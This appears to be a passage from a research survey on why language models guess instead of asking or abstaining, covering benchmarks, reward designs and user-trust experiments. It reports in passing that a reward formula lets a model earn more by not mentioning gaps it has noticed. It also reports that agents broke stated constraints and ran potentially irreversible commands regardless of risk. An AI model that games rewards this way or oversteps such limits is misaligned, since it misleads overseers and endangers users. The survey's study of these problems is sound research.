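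The two ways of scoring differ in information as well as timing, because the new method checks the later answers against the annotators' list, which the reward model doesn't have. The simulated users may also have been too helpful. Even on questions with only one valid answer, where there should be nothing to clarify, asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a user who knows the answer can still give useful hints.

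A second experiment is closer to the original puzzle because the model could either ask or answer. Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and about 56% after further training on outcomes. Llama 3's rate rose from 40% to 57%, and Gemma's rose from 43% to 61%. Changing what the preferences reward can evidently change how often a model asks.

Llama 2 was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to clarify, though. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that it was learning when asking would help that particular model, rather than which questions people label ambiguous. It did beat chance at answering directly when it could (61.9% against 55.4%). They didn't train a matching model on judgements of single replies, so we can't tell whether ordinary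 preference labels would have made Llama 2 ask less.

### Reasoning on after noticing the gap

The largest drop in AbstentionBench comes from reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from it | 46% | 81% |
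| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1, built from it | 43% | 80% |

The reported average drop of 24% means 24 percentage points, the mean of drops of 20 and 28. The models abstained about a third less often than they had at the start. They also did worse on the maths and science questions that reasoning training is supposed to help with.

The written reasoning shows how this can happen. When s1.1 received the question about bolts, it first wrote that it needed more context. It then referred to an earlier discussion of the Golden Gate Bridge, which had never taken place, and gave a final answer of 1,000,000. When it received a question about a sliding ladder, it wrote that the ladder's length was missing, but it tried several lengths and chose one of the multiple-choice answers.

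More reasoning did not reliably make models abstain more often. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, s1.1 got more answers right, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. At its default setting, o1 abstained on 66% of questions overall, about the same as an ordinary chat model.

Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning to make the models finish. That is a strong hint to give an answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill had also learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers.

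In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap without that hint. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same models and let them all write freely. They also told the models that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they noticed. The reasoning models were still less reliable at abstaining than at answering, while most of the chat models were more reliable at abstaining.

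They also gave some of the questions to people, and analysed responses from the 83 of 126 recruits who passed an attention check. Each person saw six questions, judged whether each was answerable, and then either answered it or explained what was wrong. People recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both kinds. The models abstained less accurately than people did, and their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

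The human results are only a rough comparison, because there were just 24 questions and everyone knew from the instructions and worked examples to expect unanswerable ones. People who come across a faulty maths problem without warning might well try to solve it.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a model judge to find the first sentence in each model's reasoning that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, that sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning. The models then carried on, often making up a plausible number and calculating with it.

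Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested this more directly with flawed maths problems. When a reasoning model failed to abstain, it either invented the missing detail or repeated the same reasoning until it reached its length limit. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had repeated itself, it replied "I don't know" at least once.

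Interrupting a model several times gives it several chances to say that the problem is unanswerable, so Liu and colleagues also asked it to explain why. That request reveals that the problem is flawed, though the model still has to identify the flaw. Their other check, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity during reasoning, avoids this weakness. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy at telling solvable problems from flawed ones was usually over 80%. The classifier might be detecting traces of how the researchers altered the problems, but together the results make it hard to argue that the models simply missed the flaw.

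They then used the classifier to interrupt the reasoning and encourage the model to abstain, without retraining it. One small DeepSeek model went from abstaining on 17% of flawed problems to 61%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell by only one point. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on a Qwen model, the model wrongly abstained on 33% of answerable questions.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried an even simpler change, a system prompt (standing instructions) that told models not to guess when evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions. The researchers say the prompt doesn't fix a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". "Inability" seems too strong, because a model that couldn't recognise these questions at all couldn't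 follow the instruction selectively.

### Rewarding models for abstaining

When only correct answers earn a reward, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining *c*, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is greater than *c*.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, and rewarded them for abstaining correctly as well as for answering correctly. They compared three versions of the reward. One depended only on correctness, and another also subtracted a penalty for length. The third, which they call SURE, discourages a model from reasoning on after it has noticed that something is missing:

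*r* = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Here *a* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of sentences of reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and then abstains correctly. It earns 0.625 if it writes 40 sentences in all, and about 0.92 if it stops after 12.

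The formula has a loophole, because the last term is zero if the reasoning never mentions missing information, and a wrong guess then earns 0.5. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 of 40 and then guesses wrongly earns 0.125. A model could therefore learn not to mention gaps, or to mention them later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for delay and found that models mostly shortened their reasoning, while the first mention of a gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

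On average, SURE raised abstention by 14.7% according to the paper's summary, or 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. It also shortened the reasoning by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. Results for the three smallest models on AbstentionBench questions show the gains and losses from each reward.

| Training | Abstained, subjective or false premise | Abstained, other | Correct on answerable, subjective or false premise | Correct on answerable, other |
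|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |
| Correctness and length | 73% | 84% | 57% | 64% |
| SURE | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |

The reward for correctness alone raised abstention more than SURE did, so the improvement probably came mainly from including questions that called for abstention and rewarding the models for abstaining on them. The extra term in SURE mainly helped the models keep answering well and use fewer words. The training and test questions were separate but came from the same collections, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request.

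Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead trained on maths problems with no missing information, some of them too hard for the model. The reward was 1 for a right answer, *c* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

Standard training methods can teach a model to abstain too often. When *c*, the reward for abstaining, was 0.4, a small Qwen model learned to say "I don't know" every time, for a reward of 0.40. A second copy, trained with the researchers' new method, got 21% right and abstained on 58%, for a reward of about 0.44 (0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58). Once a model abstains almost every time, it is hard for training to correct this because there are hardly any right answers left to reinforce.

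The new method instead maximises

(1 − *c*) log *p*ₛ + *c* log(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₛ is the chance of success on a problem and *p*ₑ is the chance of an error. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. A model that abstains every time therefore still gets a strong push towards solving problems.

Arora and colleagues tested the new method in three settings. In one, a robot-like agent in a maze could head for a difficult goal or an easy safe square. Standard methods often learned only to go to the safe square, while the new method reached the goal more often and with fewer errors. On AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious version of the method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points, so the model must have declined to answer nearly three-quarters of the problems.

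The third setting was Minesweeper, where a player tries to uncover squares without hitting a hidden mine. Stopping safely before finishing the puzzle earned partial credit. With *c* at 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and lost 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% when only winning counted. Caution raised its win rate, perhaps because avoiding mines for longer gave it more chances to work out where they were.

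The caution the model learned from maths also carried over to AbstentionBench. Its F1 score, which here measures how well it abstains when it should without abstaining when it shouldn't, was 0.472 at a low level of caution and 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary Qwen chat model scored 0.590. The effect of caution varied across the datasets, and Arora and colleagues don't give averages for the six scenarios, so the overall gain doesn't show that the model improved on underspecified intent in particular.

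The comparison with the chat model is also uneven. The researchers explicitly offered "I don't know" as an answer in the trained model's prompt and specified how careful it should be. They then looked for that exact phrase, so the trained model would have received no credit for a sensible clarifying question. They used AbstentionBench's own procedure for the chat model.

A model that readily says "I don't know" may still guess what a user means. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026, and includes a supplementary test in which models may abstain. The questions are meant to contain all the necessary information and have one correct answer. A model that abstains on a question about last month's interest-rate decision is missing a fact, and having the user clarify the question would not help.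 Abstaining here is therefore little evidence of whether the same model would ask a user for a missing detail, such as a dog's weight.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Experiments that changed the training give the most support to the explanation that final-answer rewards lead models to answer instead of asking. In two studies with quite different data, models abstained more when researchers gave them credit for abstaining. But this doesn't prove that final-answer rewards caused the problem, since a remedy can work whatever the original cause. Ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o have also rarely asked for clarification, so reasoning training can make the problem worse but can't be its only cause.

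A shortage of incomplete requests in the training data is a plausible reason why ordinary chat models answer instead of asking. Examples alone can change this behaviour, as they did for He and colleagues' small Granite model. Zhang and colleagues also got models to ask every time by fine-tuning them on clarifying questions. But none of these studies varied only the share of incomplete requests in a normal chat model's training data, so how much of the usual behaviour comes from that shortage is still a guess. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the data and the reward together, and the maths experiment suggests that a model can learn some caution without any examples of missing information.

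The effect of rater preferences is the hardest to judge. Outcome-based labels made models ask more, but Tülu's preference training, which used no such labels, also raised abstention. A direct test would train two copies of one model on ratings of the same pairs of replies. Raters for one copy would see only the replies, while raters for the other would also see how the conversation turned out. Researchers could then compare how often each copy asked. Zhang and colleagues describe how human raters could judge completed conversations, but their experiment used simulated users.

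## What answers lose when the model guesses

A model that guesses what a user left out will sometimes guess right. To measure how much wrong guesses worsen answers, researchers remove a detail from a request, or restore one, and compare the answers. The loss in quality varies widely with the kind of detail and with how the researchers define a good answer.

### Rewriting short factual questions

Huang and colleagues, who sorted unclear questions into four types, also studied how much such questions lower models' test scores. They took 3,824 questions from four question sets used to compare models: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and FRAMES (harder questions with several steps). A small Qwen model labelled each question as underspecified or fully specified. It labelled 15.9% of TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES as underspecified, with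 the other two in between.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did worse on the flagged questions. The lack of clarity may not be the reason, since unclear questions could also concern more obscure subjects. So the researchers had one model rewrite each flagged question to supply what was missing, and the other answer the new version. The scores below measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the accepted answer.

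| Collection | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by about 8 to 20 points. Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell slightly, though it rose on a second measure that used model judges.

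Huang and colleagues describe these gains as an upper limit, because the rewriting model had seen the accepted answer. The model needed the answer to identify which reading to restore, but it could also have added hints. The researchers checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with the answers, which rules out obvious giveaways. A rewrite of "Who is the richest club in the championship?" could still pass that check if it mentioned owners from Abu Dhabi, which points to Manchester City without naming it. The researchers rewrote only the flagged questions. Rewriting some clear ones in the same way would have shown how much of the gain came from hints.

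The labels are rough too, since the classifier was right about 74% of the time, averaged over two sets of labelled questions. If it made mistakes equally often on clear and unclear questions, it would flag at least 26% of any collection, even one with no unclear questions. It flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, so its error rate must vary with the kind of question, and there is no simple way to correct the shares.

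Some flagged questions look hard or faulty rather than unclear. One from FRAMES asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Liszt, the disease is probably typhoid, and the accepted answer is Almroth Wright. Gemini answered Edward Jenner, who developed the smallpox vaccine. The question takes several steps to solve, but its meaning is clear enough. A rewrite that mentioned typhoid would make it easier by solving some of those steps. A TriviaQA question treats "The Wedding March" and "Here Comes the Bride" as one piece of music, but Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second. Gemini answered "Wagner" and lost the point because of the question's error.

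Unclear questions very likely do lower scores on these tests, then, but by less than the table suggests.

### Research reports that answer a different question

Research agents face a harder version of the problem because they write long reports, which can be accurate and still be of no use to the person who asked. Wen and colleagues began by finding out what people leave out. Three junior researchers used DR Tulu, an open research agent, for two weeks. When a report didn't meet their needs, they reworded the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked:

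- 45% added scope, such as a period, a place or a population.
- 37% added precise terminology.
- 33% added preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison.

About a fifth added more than one kind. These figures come from three people and cover only questions that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often researchers leave such details out.

The team then removed the same kinds of detail from nearly 900 test questions. DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch (another open agent) and GPT-5.4 with search tools answered both versions of each question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the need expressed in the complete question. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, a set of academic questions from 75 fields.

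| Version of the question | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Preferences removed | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Scope removed | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Exact terms made vague | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| All of these | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The rows cover different questions, since preferences can only be removed from questions that state them. Only 27 ResearchQA questions stated any, which makes that row the least reliable. Across all three test sets, removing everything cut average scores by 26% to 65%. Removing scope or terminology usually caused a clear drop, but removing preferences often made no reliable difference.

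Wen and colleagues conclude that agents with better research skills are more sensitive to missing details, because those agents lost more points. But on ResearchQA, all three agents lost between 60% and 65% of their original score, so the better ones may have lost more points only because they started with higher scores.

The agents' citation accuracy fell much less than their scores. When all the details were missing, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claims attached to them fell from 70.9% to 68.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DR Tulu's share was poor, but it stayed at about 51%.

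A citation check compares a sentence with its source, so a report can pass the check even if the whole report is about the wrong thing. One test question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps stop bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. DR Tulu's report scored 0.83. When the mention of tonsils was removed from the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood or bleed in the lungs, and its score fell to 0.42.

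Some omissions do no harm. Another question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. With the severity removed from the question, the report still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score. A missing detail probably matters less when the rest of the question implies it.

The agents presumably drew on their training to fill the gaps. When details were missing, fewer of their search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had read. With everything removed, the agents also switched between aspects of a topic more often and found more new documents, but they made no greater use of what they found. More searching was unlikely to help much, since no web document records which operation the user had in mind.

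### Why stating an assumption did not help

With all the details removed, the agents usually answered without mentioning that anything was missing. They did so in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the test set. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did in at most 2%. If Gemini graded those clarifying questions as reports, that would explain part of GPT-5.4's drop.

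In other runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on. For three of the four kinds of removal, these reports lost more quality than those that showed no awareness of the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse, because the agents chose when to do it. Wen and colleagues suggest that they did so when the gap was larger and the user's intent was harder to infer.

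Stating an assumption also doesn't make it more likely to be right. A report that opens with "assuming you mean bleeding in the lungs" is no more useful to the surgeon than the same report without those words. The benefit comes when the user reads the assumption, corrects it and gets a second answer, but this experiment scored only the first. The earlier calculation favoured stated assumptions because it was based on users correcting wrong ones with little effort, but correcting a research agent means waiting for another long report.

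### Judging an answer without knowing who asked

Wen and colleagues could score reports against a complete question because they started with one. Most open-ended requests have no complete version. For these, Malaviya and colleagues invented a plausible user by generating follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. They then compared pairs of models in three settings:

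- **Nobody sees the context.** The models answer the bare request and the judges compare the answers, as in most tests.
- **Only the judges see it.** The models still answer the bare request, but the judges know whom the answer is for.
- **Models and judges both see it.** The models can tailor their answers.

Five model judges compared answers to 1,881 requests, and people judged a sample of 100 for each pair of models in each setting. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash won, and the rest were ties.

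| Who saw the context | People chose GPT-4o | People chose Gemini | Model judges chose GPT-4o | Model judges chose Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Models and judges | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Human and model judges both preferred Gemini's answers to GPT-4o's when no one had context about the user, but favored GPT-4o once the judges and the answering models all had it. Model judges switched as soon as they had the context themselves, while people switched only after the answering models had used it to write new answers. So people's reversal mainly suggests that GPT-4o was better at using context, and gives little reason to think they had misjudged the original answers. Their preferences between two other models, Gemma and Jamba, followed the same pattern. A ranking based on requests without context may therefore be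 a poor guide for someone who supplies details.

Context also made the judges agree more. Without it, an average of 66% to 71% of human judges, depending on the models compared, backed the most popular verdict on a pair of answers. When models and judges both had the context, 74% to 76% did. The increase was statistically significant only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1. Agreement among model judges rose by about 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

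Some of that agreement comes from the method. The context works as a checklist, and the human judges had to mark which items each answer satisfied before choosing a winner. Judges can agree more easily that an answer mentions blood pressure than that it is the better answer. Still, judges with context gave style and other surface features as their reason 5 to 7 percentage points less often, which suggests they paid more attention to what the answers said.

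### Whom a default answer suits

When a request comes without context, the model's guess about the user may suit some people better than others. To test this, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer such requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The ratings were higher for users from Western cultures, people on middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. They were also higher for people with a basic grasp of the subject than for experts.

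The researchers call this a potential bias, and the evidence for it is thin. They compared Gemini's ratings with people's on 75 requests, 25 for each of three traits. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the claim about better-off users has the weakest support. Gemini's ratings may also reflect stereotypes about what poorer users want to read.

If the pattern is real, silent guessing hurts some users more than others. When users ask for a five-day trip to Switzerland and the model plans around mid-range hotels, the answer suits those with that budget much better than those who hoped to camp. Supplying the missing context may not fully solve the problem. Even when GPT-4o had it, its answers suited some users better than others, with large differences by age, gender, and the length and detail people wanted.

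### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

The clearest comparison between missing and ambiguous information comes from agents that carry out tasks on a computer. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 such tasks. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. In one example, the complete task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the task is to produce a suitable summary, and when the goal is missing, the request identifies the file but not what to produce.

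Five models ran every version in four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. The three kinds of gap harmed the results differently.

| What was unclear | Main effect, compared with complete instructions |
|---|---|
| Goal | 57 percentage points fewer tasks completed |
| Context | About 66,600 more tokens used per run, with no gain in success |
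| Constraints | 73 points fewer runs within the rules, but only 2 points fewer tasks completed |

For all three, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. That makes sense, because an ambiguous instruction at least narrows the choice.

The figure for goals needs some care because nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask one counted as not having finished. The figure for constraints partly reflects the test's design, which held agents to rules that the instructions no longer stated clearly and gave them tools that could break those rules. Broken constraints are still a real danger, because users will notice when an agent fails to finish but may never learn that it read a confidential file while completing the work.

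The agents in *AM-Bench* had nothing real to damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests whether agents become more careful when a mistake would be serious, using instructions for managing software systems. Agents were somewhat more cautious when the intent was unclear, acting in 59% of runs when it was vaguest and 72% when it was clear. But the potential harm made almost no difference. They acted in 64% of runs when a command could do broad or irreversible damage and 66% when it couldn't.

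### How much asking recovers

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much asking questions could help coding agents recover what they lose when a request leaves out information. The study used 500 reports of problems in open-source software. GPT-4o shortened each report until an agent shouldn't have been able to solve the problem from it. Agents worked from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with instructions to question a simulated user who had the full version.

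Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, the two Claude 3.5 models up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%. The agents almost never asked unless their instructions told them to. In a separate test where questions were optional, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly decided whether to ask 74% of the time under neutral instructions and 89% under strong encouragement. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even under strong encouragement.

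The quality of their questions explained only part of the difference between the agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku obtained about the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%. The Sonnet models also tended to look through the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked immediately and averaged six questions, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4.

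Asking the user would probably recover less in practice, because vague reports from real users tend to include the kinds of error messages and code snippets that GPT-4o removed. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which few people reporting a fault would know.

Newer models still don't make full use of the answers they get. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 projects based on freelance software jobs that paid at least $4,000. Each agent questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, but only 67 of its projects passed every test. A judge scored its explanations of the clients' requirements at 87.5%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one mistake is enough to fail a project. Models that explained the requirements better also tended to build better software (a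 correlation of 0.89). Understanding the client may have improved the software, or stronger models may simply be better at both.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Users often correct a model's guess by adding details as they chat, but this works less well than one might expect. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

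One instruction was a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. In the broken-up version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user gives the numbers later and may mention the melting last. A model that has been given only the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60 may answer three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the user mentions the melting.

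Fifteen models received instructions in pieces across six kinds of task, including programming, database requests and summaries. They scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. The wording of the pieces accounts for little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single list scored 95.1% as well as they had on the original instructions.

The models could still do the tasks but had become erratic. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and measured *aptitude*, the score at the 90th percentile, and *unreliability*, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude, which is roughly what a model achieves when things go well, fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On average, models scored about 50 points higher in a good run than in a bad run of the same instruction.

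Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the trouble to early guessing. The models offered full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then patched those solutions when they should have started again. Long replies seemed to make things worse, because they contained more assumptions that a model could later mistake for something the user had said. The two reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer than the other models' and did no better.

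Repeating the details helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when the details arrived one at a time. The lower score rose to 65.3% when the user repeated all the earlier details in every message, and to 76.6% when the user restated everything in one final message. If a chat has gone wrong, users may therefore do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

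The argument for guessing first and correcting later depends on the model giving the right answer once the user corrects it, but the models in these conversations often didn't.

The test somewhat overstates how common the problem is, because few people spread a maths problem over five messages. But GPT-4o and its smaller version also became unreliable when the same information came in only two messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), scores also dropped by up to about 30% when users revealed or changed what they wanted as they went along, and GPT-5.1 often used all 100 of its allowed tool calls on programming tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting models look up documents raises their scores but doesn't remove the loss.

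Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user intends. They report that a remedy aimed at this misreading reduced the loss considerably. The small drop in aptitude fits their account.

### People describing a medical problem

In most of these experiments, simulated users supplied the missing details. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions from a set of ten everyday medical situations, and asked what kind of care each called for and which conditions might explain it. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they would normally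 use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

When given the full description directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group was just as good at choosing the level of care and better at naming conditions.

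Users' incomplete descriptions were one cause. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full description, but in only 66% to 73% of conversations with people. Missing symptoms probably explain part of that fall. Models also misread some messages, and some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The larger fall came between the model naming a relevant condition and the user including one in their final answer, and better clarifying questions would do little to prevent it.

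Clarifying questions might help with the missing symptoms, but how much is unknown. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, but no group in the study had a model set up for such an interview. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond with more questions.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly in different situations than real people. This is a reason for caution about other experiments in which a model plays the user, including those on coding agents. A simulated user that answers every question accurately may make asking look more effective than it is. Laban and Hayashi argue that their simulation errs in the opposite direction, because their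 simulated users always eventually supply everything the model needs, and real users may not.

### Comparing the losses by category

The evidence is best for incomplete requests, where the losses are large. Agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and research reports lost more quality when the scope was missing than when preferences were. Good evidence also shows that coding agents can recover much of the loss by asking questions, at least when the user is cooperative.

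For **ambiguous** requests in the narrow sense, the evidence is much thinner. The rewriting experiment included questions with an unclear reference, such as which "championship" the user meant, but the published scores don't separate them from questions that lack a standard or a date. Wen and colleagues replaced exact terms with vague ones, which usually leaves something closer to an incomplete request. For example, the score for one report fell from 0.75 to 0.25 when they changed a species name to "a fungus", which is less specific but doesn't have two meanings. *InteractComp* (2025) has a more suitable design for search agents. Each question is ambiguous and has a popular wrong answer, and the agent can find the right one by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions.

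Subjective requests are the largest gap in this evidence. Missing preferences did little harm to research reports, but a report can compare things by several standards. When someone asks which book to read next and gets one title, the answer depends on the model guessing their taste. The method can't be used for contested questions, such as who was the greatest philosopher, because they have no complete version to compare with.

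Most requests in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment were probably open-ended, since such requests are so common in the collections it drew on. Its win rates measure which of two answers judges preferred, but not how much worse off a user was with a general answer than with a tailored one. The difference could be slight for a question about antibiotics, but large for the pumpkin pie if the baker can't eat gluten.

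The results also can't be put on one scale, because a 17-point gain in matching words and a 57-point fall in completed tasks measure different things. None of these studies made a proper comparison, which would start with real requests from all four categories and ask the people who wrote them what they had wanted. The same people would then score a silent guess, a stated assumption and an answer given after a clarifying question, where possible without knowing which was which.

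## Experiments on users' trust and reliance

A model that guesses wrong gives a worse answer, but it loses the user's trust only if the user notices. Developers care about that trust. OpenAI, for example, opens its account of political bias by arguing that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Researchers have run several experiments on how a model's questions, caveats and balanced answers affect users. What people say about a model often differs from what they do with its answers.

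*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise models' answers in real conversations, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Suppose a dog owner asks a chatbot what dose of a medicine to give her dog. She trusts the chatbot if she thinks it is dependable, and she relies on it if she gives the dose it suggests. Her reliance is warranted only if that dose is correct. Over many questions, warranted reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

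Chat logs are weak evidence of users' trust and reliance, because people may correct a model or restart a chat while still trusting it, or leave without complaint even though they don't trust it.

### Clarifying questions before a faulty answer

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested what people do with a model's answer after it has asked them clarifying questions. They recruited 180 people online and gave each person three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. The model asked half of the participants two clarifying questions before it answered, and answered the other half straight away.

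Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For the lock, one part required installation within a week but left open whether to fit the lock oneself or pay someone to do it. A written brief stated the requirements, so the clarifying questions covered only preferences. They covered two of the three parts.

Every participant got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty answer about the lock might let the user fit it themselves, as they wished, but require a mounting bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Anyone who compared the answer with the brief could see the problem. Participants then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

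Zheng and colleagues planted broken requirements rather than factual errors because, in a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error.

| | No questions | Two questions first | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
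| Named the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who had answered questions were happier with the assistant and checked its answers less. Their acceptance rate rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones, so they didn't clearly get worse at telling good answers from bad.

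Whether that harms users depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A decision can be counted as right if the person accepts a correct answer or asks for changes to a faulty one. Two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were faulty, and people were right about 61% of the time without questions and 57% with them. If only one answer in ten were faulty and people behaved the same way, the figures would be 61% and 73%. This calculation is rough, because someone who asks for changes to a correct answer may just prefer another option.

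People who were asked questions accepted more faulty answers than people who were not, almost entirely when the fault was in a part the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault in one of those parts and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions. They were also less likely to name a fault in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%).

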